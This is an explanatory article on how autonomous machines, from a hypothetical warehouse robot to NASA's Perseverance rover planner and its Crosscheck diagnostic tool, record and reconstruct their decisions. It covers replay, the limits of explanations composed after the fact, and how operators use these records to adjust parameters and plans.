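# How autonomous machines record and explain their decisions so that operators can adjust them

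## What a decision record is and how operators use one

Autonomous machines, such as planetary rovers, automated insulin pumps, driverless cars and warehouse robots, sense their surroundings, choose what to do and act without a person approving each step. Since nobody watches most of these choices, the people responsible for a machine usually discover a bad one from its effects and have to work out the cause from whatever data the machine kept. A decision record is an entry in that data that stores a choice, the alternatives to it, and the inputs, parameter values and rule that supported it. An operator here is anyone who runs, maintains or configures the machine, including a patient who sets their own insulin system. Operators use decision records to find out why a machine did something and, if the reason was poor, to change its settings.

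The call for proposals for the US National Science Foundation's *Smart and Autonomous Systems (S&AS)* program, which had deadlines from 2018 to 2020, defines the machines in question as physical systems that rely on "high-level cognition" to sense complicated surroundings, exchange information and decide what to do. They work for long periods with little or no supervision while conditions change in unforeseen ways. The last requirement excludes pre-programmed factory robots. The agency also wanted these systems to behave predictably and to be "capable of explaining themselves" to the people who work with them, but it did not specify what an explanation must contain.

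### What a machine must account for after a mission

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) gives a fuller specification. Its model case is a military robot that receives instructions, carries out its mission with little or no contact, and is then debriefed by a human supervisor. The robot should return with records of the decisions it made while planning, acting and monitoring, and be able to produce a summary report and answer questions about particular choices. For each planning decision, it has to give the alternatives, the expected results of each, and why it chose one over the others. It also has to report what it did, in as much detail as the supervisor wants, and explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It has to put all of this in terms people already use, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

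Langley and colleagues think explaining decisions after a mission is "far more difficult" than explaining single choices as they arise, as a recommender system does when it suggests a film. They say little about why, but their requirements suggest a reason. A recommender still has its inputs when the user asks. A robot back from a six-hour mission has to find the right choice among thousands, possibly made under a plan it has since dropped, and the sensor readings behind that choice are gone unless the robot saved them. They therefore require an episodic memory, a stored history of states, actions and the options the machine weighed. A later paper, *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019), adds that the machine must index this history so that it can find the entry a question refers to.

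### A robot stops in an aisle

In an invented example, a warehouse robot rounds the end of a rack at 10:42, stops in aisle 14 and stays there until a worker restarts it by hand. It stops because of a strip of loose plastic wrap hanging 2.6 m ahead. The robot's software estimates a 0.35 probability that the strip is a person, and its rule is to stop for anything within 3.0 m that scores above 0.30. Below that score, the robot would only slow down. The software also evaluates a path around the strip, but that would leave 0.4 m between the robot and the rack, less than the 0.5 m minimum.

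The stopping distance, the person threshold and the minimum clearance are parameters, which are values that people can set to change what the machine decides. "Stay at least 0.5 m from the rack" is a constraint, a condition that a plan or action must satisfy. The rationale is the evidence and rule that led the machine to choose one option over the others. In this case, there was a possible person at 2.6 m, the stopping rule applied, and the way around was too narrow.

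How much the operator can reconstruct depends on what the robot recorded. A sensor log holds raw measurements such as camera images and laser ranges. An event log is a time-stamped list of what happened, without the reasons. A state snapshot is a stored copy of all the data the decision software held at one moment, including its map, the objects it was tracking and its parameter values.

| Stored data | What the operator learns about the stop | Parameter the operator could correct |
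|---|---|---|
| Sensor log | Plastic wrap hung 2.6 m ahead; whether it mattered is unclear | Sensor settings, such as camera exposure |
| Event log | Stop in aisle 14 at 10:42:07, manual restart at 10:43:31 | None with any confidence |
| Decision record | Possible person (0.35) within 3.0 m; way around too narrow (0.4 m) | Stopping distance, person threshold or rack clearance |
| State snapshot | Little at first sight; after re-running the software, the choice under any setting | Any parameter that the decision software reads |

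An operator with only the event log might well suspect the brakes, or route the robots around aisle 14 permanently. The decision record is more useful partly because it includes the alternatives to stopping. People tend to ask why the robot stopped *rather than* slowed down, and an answer to this kind of question is called a contrastive explanation. What the operator finds to fix depends on the comparison, since "Why stop rather than slow down?" leads to the person threshold, while "Why stop rather than steer around?" leads to the rack clearance.

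### Writing the reason down or recovering it later

A robot can record its reasons when it makes a decision, as some insulin delivery systems do for each dose. In *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, Temel (2026) simulated a warehouse robot that does so ten times a second. Each entry contains the command, the alternatives, the reason for the choice and the conditions that would have changed it. In one scenario, the robot stopped when a worker was 1.5 m away. The entry included the distance, a collision risk of 0.70 and the condition under which the robot would have slowed instead, which was the worker being at least 2.0 m away.

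Recording a decision takes only 0.12 milliseconds of computing time, but the records need a lot of storage. Each takes up 2 to 5 kilobytes, so one robot fills 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day. Temel estimates that a fleet of 100,000 robots that keeps its records for six months needs more than 30 petabytes (30 million gigabytes). Temel therefore proposes keeping full detail for all decisions for 24 hours, and after that only for flagged decisions, with summaries of the rest. This works well for a stop that somebody reports the same day, but less well for a slow pattern of needless stops, which an operator might not notice for a month.

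In Temel's simulation of 500 decisions, five records were also lost to write timeouts under heavy load, which is when an operator is most likely to want them. Temel counts 23 of the 500 decisions as not fully reconstructable, which does not match the 98.1 percent reconstructability reported for the same runs. Neither figure is strong evidence about real robots, since Temel chose the fault rates in advance. The measure also checks only that the log contains an action, some alternatives and a rationale, so a record with a wrong rationale would pass.

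The other method is replay, which means running the decision software again on recorded inputs to see how it reached its choice. The robot does not need to compose any reasons, and operators can later ask questions that no designer anticipated. The replay tool for the Perseverance rover is based on this idea. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes a version for robots that run on a behavior tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that the software checks in a fixed order. The robot saves every change in its state variables and the result of each step in the tree. When someone asks "why A and not B?", the method rebuilds the state at that moment, changes one variable, re-runs the decision logic and checks whether B comes out. It repeats this for other variables, and if no single change is enough, it tries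 combinations. For the robot in aisle 14, it would find that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the person score had been 0.30 or less.

Love and colleagues tested the method by altering one variable in randomly generated trees and, when the behavior changed, asking the method why. The behavior changed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the method listed the altered variable among its explanations every time. It did equally well on a larger simulated task with 26 state variables and never took much more than a second. However, it returned as many as 37 explanations for a single question on that task, so someone still has to pick the one worth acting on. The method can also find only causes that its designers included in its model of the robot and its surroundings.

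It also assumes that the decision software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, but real robot software often is not. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) ran one recorded drive 100 times per processor through a program that estimates position from laser scans. The program used ROS 2, a common framework in which many small processes exchange messages. On one desktop processor, all the runs gave the same result. On two server processors, the results varied because small differences in timing changed the order in which the processes handled their messages, and on a small ARM chip the estimate failed altogether. They then ran everything in a single process in a fixed order, and the results were identical across all runs and processors. Their tool is meant for simulation and debugging, and does not change how the deployed robot runs.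 A replay can therefore give the same result every time and still differ from what happened in the aisle, so the operator should first check that it reproduces the original stop with the original settings.

Recording enough for an exact replay takes more resources than recording reasons. *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems* (Sundmark, Thane and colleagues, 2003) describes adding replay to the control system of an ABB industrial robot, which had about 2.5 million lines of code. The most demanding recording function took 3 percent of processor time, which they found acceptable, but the data came to 2 megabytes a second, or about 7 gigabytes an hour. That is 40 to 100 times the rate of Temel's decision records, although the machines are very different. Their recorder wrote into buffers of fixed size and overwrote the oldest entries, a problem that proposals for robot flight recorders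 also have to solve. Recording can add more overhead when programs run on several processors at once. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey, lists one tool with an average overhead of about 13 percent and another with 44 percent.

### Why an explanation composed afterwards may be wrong

A simpler option is to give the event log to a language model and ask why the robot stopped. Its answer might be that a worker was crossing the aisle. This is a sensible guess, and an operator who believed it would remind staff about walkways and leave the threshold unchanged.

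Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which name the factors that produced the decision. A separate generator trained on examples of good explanations tends to produce plausible text, but that text is not guaranteed to be faithful. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer may also be unfaithful, because it comes from a further computation that may not involve whatever caused the answer. Langley rejects such after-the-fact rationalizations and concludes that machines should make decisions by transparent methods, which excludes opaque policies learned from large datasets.

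Even a reason recorded before an action may not be what produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies driving models that write out their reasoning before they choose a path. It compares two versions of one model on 200 driving scenes, before and after further training for more accurate paths. The paths often improved where the written reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. The paper points out that a model's reasoning can fit its action at every step even if the model computes the action without using that reasoning. A decision record is faithful when the same rule produces both the entry and the action.

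*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, reports that language models' explanations of their own behavior helped other models predict it. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. These explanations therefore do carry information, and Jacovi and Goldberg themselves want faithfulness judged by degree, not as a yes-or-no verdict. An operator can use an explanation that is often right to decide where to look first, but it is a weak basis for changing a safety distance.

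An operator can test whether an explanation gives the real reason for a decision by changing the input and checking whether the decision changes. Foutter and colleagues did this with driving models, editing images to see whether the models' actions and stated reasons responded. In aisle 14, the operator can delete the plastic strip from the recorded sensor data and run the replay again. If the robot still stops, the strip was not the reason. This test is better than asking operators whether an explanation seems right. Langley and colleagues would include people's ratings of clarity and trust when judging such systems, but Jacovi and Goldberg object that human judgment of this kind measures how plausible an explanation is, not whether it gives the real reason.

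### Testing a new setting on old stops

Suppose the operator decides that 3.0 m is too cautious and wants to try 2.0 m. The robots have recorded 200 stops. Someone checks the camera images, because the software's own labels may be wrong, and finds that 190 stops were for objects and 10 were for people. The operator replays all 200 with the shorter distance, which removes 150 of the stops for objects and 3 of the stops for people.

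The shorter distance would eliminate 153 of the 200 stops, or 77 percent, including 79 percent of the needless stops and 30 percent of those that protect people. The second figure is only three stops out of ten, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent. The operator should next open those three records. If one of them shows a worker stepping out from between the racks, the operator should leave the distance unchanged and try something else, perhaps a person threshold of 0.40, which would have let the robot slow down for the plastic strip. The same 200 stops can be used to test that threshold, but not a longer distance, because the new stops would occur among the thousands of uneventful passes that the operator left out.

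However, "removes" is too strong, because the replay shows only that the software would not have ordered a stop at the recorded moment. In aisle 14, the real robot stopped 2.6 m from the plastic, so there is no recording of the view from 2.0 m. With the new setting, it would have kept moving, and a moment later it might have recognized the plastic or stopped anyway. The outcome is harder to predict for the three people, because each of them reacted to a robot that had stopped. Someone who walked calmly past a stationary robot might have jumped back from a moving one, or might not have noticed it.

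This limit applies to any recording of a machine operating among people. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that real driving yields one outcome per episode, and the outcome of a different action is never available. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a test on recorded logs scores the software in situations the original driver got into, whereas on the road the software has to handle situations created by its own actions.

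Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how large the error can get. They ran four driving programs through reconstructions of real street scenes, once with the other cars replaying their recorded movements and once with the other cars braking when something blocked them. Over 656 paired runs, collisions that were not the test car's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end crashes, in which a replayed car drove into a test car that had left its recorded path. Collisions that were the test car's fault went from 113 to 139, a difference that could be chance. Replay had made the driving programs look far more crash-prone than they were. In the warehouse, replay could just as easily make a robot look safer than it is, because the recorded worker may walk clear of a robot that would have startled him in reality.

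Simulating people who react would remove that error but introduce another, because their reactions would be guesses. Li and colleagues say the same of their simulated traffic, which nobody has yet compared with real driving. Operators will find replay most useful for rejecting settings that fail at the first changed decision. A setting that passes still needs a supervised trial in a real aisle.

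## How the Perseverance rover schedules its day and records its decisions

NASA's Perseverance rover has drawn up its own daily schedule on Mars since 5 October 2023. Its operators, led from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, still choose the activities. A program on the rover, the onboard planner, decides when each one starts, when to warm up the hardware and when to sleep. Operators send instructions for one to three Martian days (sols, each about 24 hours and 40 minutes) at a time and learn the results when the rover next sends data. The planner may rebuild the schedule dozens of times in one sol. For each version, the rover sends the data the planner started from and the schedule it produced, but not the reasons, so engineers rerun the planner's code on Earth to recover them.

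### From fixed times to a plan file

Like earlier Mars rovers, Perseverance spent its first two and a half years following a master sequence, a list of commands with a fixed start time for each block of work. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a drive starts at 13:12:34 and the imaging after it at 15:19:50. If the drive ended at 14:20, the rover would sit idle for an hour, awake and using power. Operators still padded the expected durations, because a late finish could cancel the next activity and everything that depended on it. According to *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022), the padding kept such failures to fewer than one plan in 100, but it also meant lost time. On the older Curiosity rover, blocks of commands finished more than 20 percent early on average.

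Operators now send a plan file, which replaces most of the clock times with ranges and conditions.

| What operators set | Example | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Drive ranks above an extra photograph | The planner places the drive first |
| Time window and cutoff | Remote science between 11:30 and 13:30 | Other start times are out; the rover aborts an activity that runs past its cutoff |
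| Duration and power | Remote science takes 53 minutes | The planner can forecast battery charge and peak power |
| Dependency | Imaging only after the drive | The planner leaves the imaging out until it can satisfy the condition |
| Heating | Mast and cameras must be warm | The planner adds heating before and during the activity |
| Shared resources | Arm and wheels never move together | The two activities cannot overlap |

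Operators also set limits for the whole plan, such as the minimum battery charge and the charge that must be left for the next plan. If an observation has to happen at an exact moment, they can shrink its window to a single start time, as in the old method.

### How the planner builds a schedule

*The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) describes how the planner builds a schedule. The planner first reads the rover's current state, including its battery charge and which activities have finished. It reserves time for the communication windows, which it cannot move, and for any activities that are about to start. Then it goes through the remaining activities one at a time, in order of priority.

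For each activity, the planner starts with the permitted start times and removes those that would break a constraint. It finds these using timelines, which forecast quantities such as battery charge and power draw over the coming hours. If the activity needs warm hardware, the planner also calculates the heating time. This depends on the time of day, so the planner divides the sol into blocks of 10 to 15 minutes and treats the temperature as constant within each.

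Next, the planner looks for a time when the battery can cover the activity, the heating and the hours awake. The rover uses more power awake than its generator supplies, so the battery charges only during sleep (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021, *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). If the planner finds a suitable time, it schedules the activity then, updates the timelines and goes on to the next activity. Otherwise it leaves the activity out of that schedule.

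Within a run, the planner never moves or deletes an activity it has already placed. Suppose a 90-minute drive may start at any time from 12:00 to 14:00, and a 20-minute photograph, which needs the rover to stand still, must start between 12:00 and 12:30. The drive has the higher priority, so the planner places it first, at 12:00, and the photograph no longer fits. Both would have fitted if the drive had started at 12:20, but the planner does not go back to check. An operator who saw only that the photograph was missing might not realize that the drive's start time was the cause, and might blame the battery or the heaters instead.

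The planner works this way because trying other arrangements would take too much computing time. The rover's processor runs at 133 megahertz and handles about 90 software tasks. Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*, reports that a planning run averaged six seconds in the first year. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, write that the software is "not an optimal planner" and that leaving some time and energy unused is acceptable. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, write that about nine activities in ten start as early as their windows allow, which may surprise operators who expect the rover to minimize heating and time awake.

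To keep runs short, the planner also limits how many activities it considers at once. A plan can hold up to 100, and the rest wait in a queue until earlier ones finish. An activity may therefore be missing from an early schedule because the planner has not considered it yet.

### When the planner runs again

The planner runs when a new plan starts, when the rover wakes up and about once an hour while it is awake. It also runs when an activity fails, or ends much earlier or later than scheduled. In each run, the planner can rearrange any activity that has not started, except those inside the commit window, a short period ahead of the current time. It cannot schedule new activities to start in that period, because their start time might pass before the run ends.

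A second program, the plan controller, makes smaller adjustments about once a second without rerunning the planner. If the rover is idle and the next activity is ready, the controller starts that activity early. If the motors are still too cold for a drive, it delays the drive. If the delay grows too long, it rejects the drive and the planner runs again. On a sol when the motors warm up faster than predicted, the drive starts and ends early, the planner moves the next observation to an earlier time, and the rover goes to sleep sooner.

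Either program can therefore set an activity's start time. Engineers who want to know why a drive began at 12:47 first have to find out whether the planner chose that time or the controller changed it.

### Sending the inputs and recomputing the reasons

Reich and Chien (2025) report in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that the rover's scheduler ran between 5 and 55 times per sol in flight, with an average of about 16. Each run goes through many partial schedules. If a run checked 20 activities against six kinds of constraint, it would produce 120 results. That would add up to about 1,900 results on an average sol and 6,600 on the busiest. A warehouse robot like the one Temel simulated makes far more decisions, but it can write them to a disk on site. The rover has to send its records to Earth over a limited radio link that it also needs for images and measurements.

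JPL's solution begins with a record called PlanSummary. It holds a snapshot of the entire schedule, including whether each activity is waiting, running or finished, and the conditions at the start and end. Operators can see from it what the planner scheduled and what it left out, but not which constraint ruled an activity out.

To reconstruct the planner's decisions, engineers use a diagnostic tool called test_gen, which reruns the planner's scheduling code from the initial conditions the rover recorded. Because the tool runs on Earth, it can write out every step without using the radio link. It also reconstructs the forecasts of energy, peak power and shared resources that the planner used. For the missing photograph, the trace would show that the planner scheduled the drive at 12:00, which left the photograph with no permitted start time. The rover stores a state snapshot, and engineers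 produce a decision record from it only when someone needs one.

This works because the planner has few inputs, and most come from Earth. Operators already have the plan file, the parameter values and the heating tables, so the rover has to send only what it measured or estimated itself. The planner also appears to be deterministic, since the published descriptions of the algorithm contain no random step. The commit window has a fixed length, so a replay doesn't need to recover it. JPL considered adjusting the length to the expected duration of each run, based partly on how long the previous run took, but Reich and Chien say the benefit did not justify the extra complexity.

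A replay fails if any input, including the flight software, differs from what the rover used. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) describes a new software release that included fixes to the planner, for which testers repeated a large share of their tests. To replay a sol from before such an update, engineers need the old code and that sol's settings and heating tables. The heating data are a plausible source of mistakes, since *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) reports that preparing them still requires manual review and is prone to operator error. A planner that tried random alternatives or learned from each sol would need even more records, because its choices would depend on the random numbers or on everything it had learned.

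PlanSummary contains the schedule that the rover produced, so engineers can check a replay against it, as in the warehouse example. Reich and Chien don't report how often the two agree. Because test_gen reruns the scheduling code, engineers can use it to explain the planner's choices but not the controller's adjustments between planner runs. For those, they depend on the recorded activity states and the event log.

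### How a simulated sol differs from a real one

Operators also need to predict what the planner will do with tomorrow's plan. They build the plan with Copilot, a ground scheduler that has used the same core algorithm since the rover landed. A companion tool, Crosscheck, displays the scheduler's steps. Operators then test the finished plan file in SSim, a simulator built from the rover's flight software modules. SSim produces the first schedule, simulates the sol and reschedules as the simulated activities end.

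Connell and colleagues list three ways in which SSim differs from flight. Activities do not last exactly as long in the simulator as on Mars, so the planner runs again at different moments. The simulator also relies on predicted battery charge and temperatures, whereas the rover estimates its charge from its own hardware data and reads its temperatures from sensors. SSim applies the same rules to different numbers, so it can schedule an activity that the rover drops, or drop one that the rover runs. A replay in test_gen avoids much of this mismatch because it starts from conditions recorded in flight.

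The energy predictions are a known weak point. In March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues wrote that the mission still used three different power models and had not reconciled them. The ground model tends to underestimate the available energy, so operators mark less important activities as optional, which keeps them out of the ground energy forecast, and let the rover run them if it has the power. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully. This is consistent with the ground model underestimating energy, although operators presumably chose activities that they thought were likely to run.

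JPL at first intended to simulate many possible versions of each sol before sending a plan. Hazelrig and colleagues report that operators now simulate only the most likely version and deal with real problems as they arise. They argue that this is usually enough, because daylight, heating and shared instruments leave the rover few sensible ways to arrange a sol. Some sols will still unfold in ways nobody simulated, so operators depend more on the data the rover sends back.

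### Displaying what happened

Under the old system, everything started at its planned time, so the plan was also an adequate record of the sol. The rover's actual schedule can now differ greatly from the plan, so JPL built new tools to display it. The SP Dashboard ("SP" stands for Simple Planner, JPL's name for the onboard planner and its ground tools) shows how the schedule changed over the sol. Operators can look up the state of any activity and the settings they originally gave it. The dashboard displays data from both SSim and the rover, so operators can read the predicted and actual sols in the same format.

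A second tool, AutoRML, copies the original plan and changes the times to match the latest data from the rover. Operators open this "as-run" plan in COCPIT, the program in which they built the original, so they can see when the drive took place without learning a new format. Despite the name, part of an as-run plan can be a prediction, because the rover often sends data before a plan is finished. Those data combine what has happened so far with the planner's forecast for the rest.

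The as-run plan is essentially an event log laid out as a plan. It shows that the photograph is missing, but an engineer still needs test_gen to find out why. Engineers also use the as-run plan to prepare for the next sol. They take the expected power use from it and start SSim from the last known state of the schedule, so that errors in the previous prediction do not carry over into the next one. For about the first six months, a specialist called the OBP Chair (for "onboard planner") produced the as-run plan and helped colleagues interpret the planner's behavior. Other engineers have since taken over that work.

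### Testing and use on Mars

The planner was hard to test because small differences in temperature or duration lead to different schedules, and every new run multiplies the number of possible schedules. The testers mostly checked one capability at a time, but they also converted real plans from the rover's first 600 sols into the new format. Most tests ran in software that simulated the rover at several times normal speed. Some ran on a spare flight computer and on a nearly identical rover on Earth.

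Parjan and Gaines describe a test of dependencies with five activities, A to E. Activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. Activity D required C to have "finished or not been scheduled", and E required the same of D. When the tester forced A to fail, the planner correctly dropped C and still ran D and E. If D had required C to have finished, the planner would have dropped D too, so a small difference in the wording of a dependency can affect how many of a sol's activities still run after one failure. The test also required the rover to report the completion status of its activities.

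For the first release, Parjan and Gaines report 32 groups of tests, 154 requirements met, and 57 anomalies found and resolved. Reich and Chien later report 35 groups with 182 test cases, 139 requirements and guidance items passed, and 59 problem reports. They do not explain why the number of requirements is lower, but they may have counted differently. Several of the most serious anomalies involved heating, the most complicated part of the planner.

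JPL then gradually handed control to the planner. Between May and July 2023, the planner ran the real rover three times, first for about 30 minutes with dummy activities, then with heating, sleep and communication, and finally for a whole sol of real work. In August, operators rehearsed two sols with the rover on Earth, using the data from the first to plan the second. They met every process objective, including delivering the as-run plan, but only partly met an objective for heating that continued from one plan into the next. More than 150 staff also took a training course.

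After October 2023, operators gave the planner more freedom in phases. In the first phase, activities could start early or late but had to stay mostly in order, which made the rover easier to predict while operators learned to trust it. The second phase added reordering and optional activities, and by May 2024 the operators had all the capabilities they wanted. They never switched on several others that the software supports, such as extending activities to fill spare time. Waldram says the benefit did not justify the extra testing and development.

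Reich and Chien give figures for the planner's use up to January 2025, and Chien extends them to September.

| | To 29 January 2025 | To 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 |
| Sols | 429 | 656 |
| Scheduling runs | 6,917 | 10,688 |
| Activities requested by operators | 7,810 | 11,864 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km |
| Rock cores collected | 4 | 8 |

The planner averaged just over 16 runs per sol in both periods, so the amount engineers might need to reconstruct has stayed about the same. JPL has not had to give up the planner because of problems in flight, although it went back to master sequences for software updates and during solar conjunction, when the Sun disrupts radio contact. These figures come from the people who built and run the system and are good evidence that the planner works day to day, but they do not include how often engineers used test_gen or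 how often it found the cause of a problem.

The benefits are harder to measure because no second rover was doing the same work under the old system. Moffi and colleagues report the clearest case. On sols 942 and 947, Perseverance tried to collect a rock sample and failed. Each time, the planner shut the rover down early, which saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge. That left enough energy to try again on the next sol instead of spending a sol recharging.

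## How rover operators learn why an activity was dropped and what they change

When Copilot, the ground scheduler, leaves an activity out of the next plan, the operator gets a link to Crosscheck, a tool that shows why the activity did not fit. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) points out that a misplaced activity is usually easy to diagnose, because the operator can see where it went and infer which constraint is missing. When an activity is absent from the schedule, the operator has much less information. Crosscheck therefore identifies the activity that blocked it and the constraints that conflict, so that the operator can change the plan before sending it to Mars.

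### Finding the activity that got in the way

The scheduler places activities in priority order and never moves one it has placed, so when an activity fails to fit, higher-priority activities have usually taken the time or resources it needed. Crosscheck looks for the failure step, the earliest point in the priority order at which the activity no longer fits. It does this by rerunning the scheduler on shortened plans, each containing only the first few activities followed by the failed one.

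Suppose an imaging activity is 16th in the order and does not fit in the plan. Crosscheck first tries it after the top 7 activities, and it fits. It then fails after 11, fits after 9 and fails after 10, so the tenth activity is the obstacle. This binary search halves the remaining range with every run, so it takes 4 runs here instead of as many as 15, and about 7 for a plan with 100 activities.

A shortened plan can also produce a false failure. If the imaging has to follow a drive, it cannot fit into a plan that lacks the drive. Crosscheck therefore ignores a dependency until the shortened plan includes the required activity. If several activities could satisfy a requirement, such as "drill stowed", Crosscheck ignores that requirement until the plan includes all of those with a higher priority than the failed activity.

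*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways to repair the plan. The operator can change the constraints of the conflicting activity, change something placed even earlier so that the conflicting activity moves, or change the constraints of the failed activity. If the activity fails even in an otherwise empty plan, the operator may have to add something, such as an activity that stows the drill. A repair can expose a second obstacle further down the order, so the operator may need to run Crosscheck again.

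### When shared heating misleads the search

A binary search works only if an activity that no longer fits in the plan never fits again as more activities are added. This is normally true of the rover's plans, because each added activity uses time, power or energy. Heating is an exception. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) notes that activities that need the same part of the rover warm can save energy by sharing the heating. Adding one activity can therefore make room for another.

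Suppose the imaging is eighth in the order. The second activity leaves too little energy to warm the camera mast for the imaging. The fifth warms the mast anyway, so the imaging fits again. The sixth then occupies the cameras for the whole period in which the imaging could start, so the imaging is dropped. Crosscheck tests the imaging after the first three activities (it fails), after the first one (it fits) and after the first two (it fails). It then reports that the second activity blocked the imaging through lack of energy. If an operator trims the second activity, the imaging will still be dropped, because the sixth still occupies the cameras.

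Agrawal and colleagues write that changing activities placed after the failure step cannot help, but here moving the sixth activity would solve the problem. The search identified the second activity, which did turn a success into a failure, but the operator needs to change a different one. Sharing the rover's awake time could have the same effect.

Agrawal and colleagues do not discuss this case, so it is hard to tell how often it misleads anyone. Trying the activity at every position in the order would be an easy way to avoid the problem. They estimate that the scheduler runs several thousand times slower on the rover than on a laptop. A run on the rover averages about six seconds, so a hundred runs on the ground should take roughly a second or less.

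### Finding the smallest set of conflicting constraints

Once Crosscheck has the failure step, it examines the failed activity's constraints at that point. The scheduler first works out when each of seven kinds of constraint would allow the activity to run:

- its time windows
- its dependencies on other activities
- shared resources, such as the arm
- the state the rover must be in
- the changes the activity makes to that state
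- data volume
- radio passes that it may not overlap

The activity can start only at a time that all seven allow. If there is no such time, Crosscheck looks for the smallest sets of constraints that cannot all hold. It checks each constraint alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on until it finds a conflict. It then reports every conflicting set of that size. The paper's text is a better guide for rebuilding the tool than its printed pseudocode, which misplaces a bracket in the binary search and reverses the stopping condition in the conflict search.

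In a simple case, imaging may start between 13:00 and 14:00 but must follow a drive that ends at 14:10. Each constraint allows some start times, but the two have none in common, so Crosscheck reports the time window and the dependency as the conflict. The operator has two possible repairs:

- **Extend the imaging window**, for example to 14:30. The imaging can then start at 14:10, in slightly different light.
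- **Make the drive end by 14:00.** A 90-minute drive would have to start by 12:30 instead of 12:40. The motors may be colder at that time and need more heating.

Crosscheck leaves the choice between the options to the scientists, who know whether the later light is acceptable, and the engineers, who know whether the rover can spare the energy.

A conflict among three constraints is harder to spot. Suppose the imaging needs morning or afternoon light, must follow a drive that ends at 12:00, and requires a camera mast that another activity uses from 13:00 for the rest of the day.

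| Constraints considered | Possible start times |
|---|---|
| Time windows | 10:00–11:00 or 14:00–15:00 |
| Dependency on the drive | From 12:00 |
| Camera mast | Until 13:00 |
| Time windows and dependency | 14:00–15:00 |
| Time windows and mast | 10:00–11:00 |
| Dependency and mast | 12:00–13:00 |
| All three | None |

An operator who compared the constraints two at a time would find no conflict. Changing any one of the three can solve the problem. The operator could allow imaging at midday, finish the drive before 11:00 or free the mast for part of the afternoon.

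This conflict is possible only because the imaging has two separate time windows. If each constraint allowed a single unbroken period and every pair overlapped, all three would overlap. The period that begins last would have to begin before the first one ends, and every moment between those two points would lie in all three periods. Separate windows are a normal part of the design, and Rabideau and Benowitz (2017) already allowed each activity several ranges of start times in *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover*.

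Agrawal and colleagues found no smallest conflict with more than three constraints in realistic plans. With seven kinds of constraint, Crosscheck therefore has to check at most 63 combinations in such plans. If conflicts could be any size, it might have to check up to 127, and that limit roughly doubles with each kind added. They acknowledge that an older algorithm, QuickXplain, scales better, but finding the smallest conflicts was not what slowed Crosscheck down.

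Crosscheck stops searching once it finds the smallest conflicts, so it can miss larger ones. If one pair of constraints clashes and three others clash as a group, the operator sees only the pair at first. The tool also lists constraints that nobody can change in practice. In one example from Yelamanchili and colleagues, an observation clashed with a radio pass that the operators could not move, so the only realistic repair was to change the observation's time window.

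### Energy, power, sleep and heating

An activity can satisfy all seven kinds of constraint and still fail, because the scheduler next has to fit in its heating and the time the rover must be awake. Crosscheck reports a failure at this stage if the activity would:

- take the battery below its minimum charge
- exceed the limit on peak power
- leave the rover awake or asleep for too short a time
- need a heater when the rover may not use it
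- need heating before the plan begins or after it ends

The scheduler may try several start times and reject each for a different reason, so Crosscheck lists every reason it encountered.

Several activities often combine to cause an energy shortage. The operator can click on any time in the energy forecast to see how much energy each activity has used since the plan began, listed from most to least. For peak power, the list includes only the activities drawing power at that moment.

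In an example plan from Agrawal and colleagues, warming the wheel motors had used about 232 watt-hours by 08:50, warming the arm 162 and warming the mast 19. The scheduler adds heating automatically, so operators had not entered these items themselves. To save energy, they would have to move the drive or the arm work to a warmer time of day.

The energy list can include activities that did not cause the shortage. If the battery was full at noon, activities that finished before noon could not have caused a shortage at 16:00, but the list still includes them. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this and to have Crosscheck suggest specific changes to constraints.

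### What users thought of Crosscheck

The developers held weekly test sessions in which science staff created plans, ran Copilot and used Crosscheck to diagnose failures. The staff liked the tool and could usually tell what to change just from the short notes attached to a failed activity. Some terms were unfamiliar, such as "valid intervals", the times that a constraint allows. Users also had to know that the scheduler works in order of priority, and the developers expected new users to need in-depth training.

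This is useful feedback on the design but weak evidence that Crosscheck improves plans. It comes from the developers and predates the landing, and they do not report how many people took part or how often a diagnosis was right. They also did not compare users with and without Crosscheck. A simple test could have two groups repair the same failed plans, one with only the schedule and the other with Crosscheck, and count the minutes and attempts each needed. An earlier scheduler for the Rosetta comet orbiter would have been a natural comparison, because it displayed each scheduling step but left operators to infer which earlier activity caused the problem.

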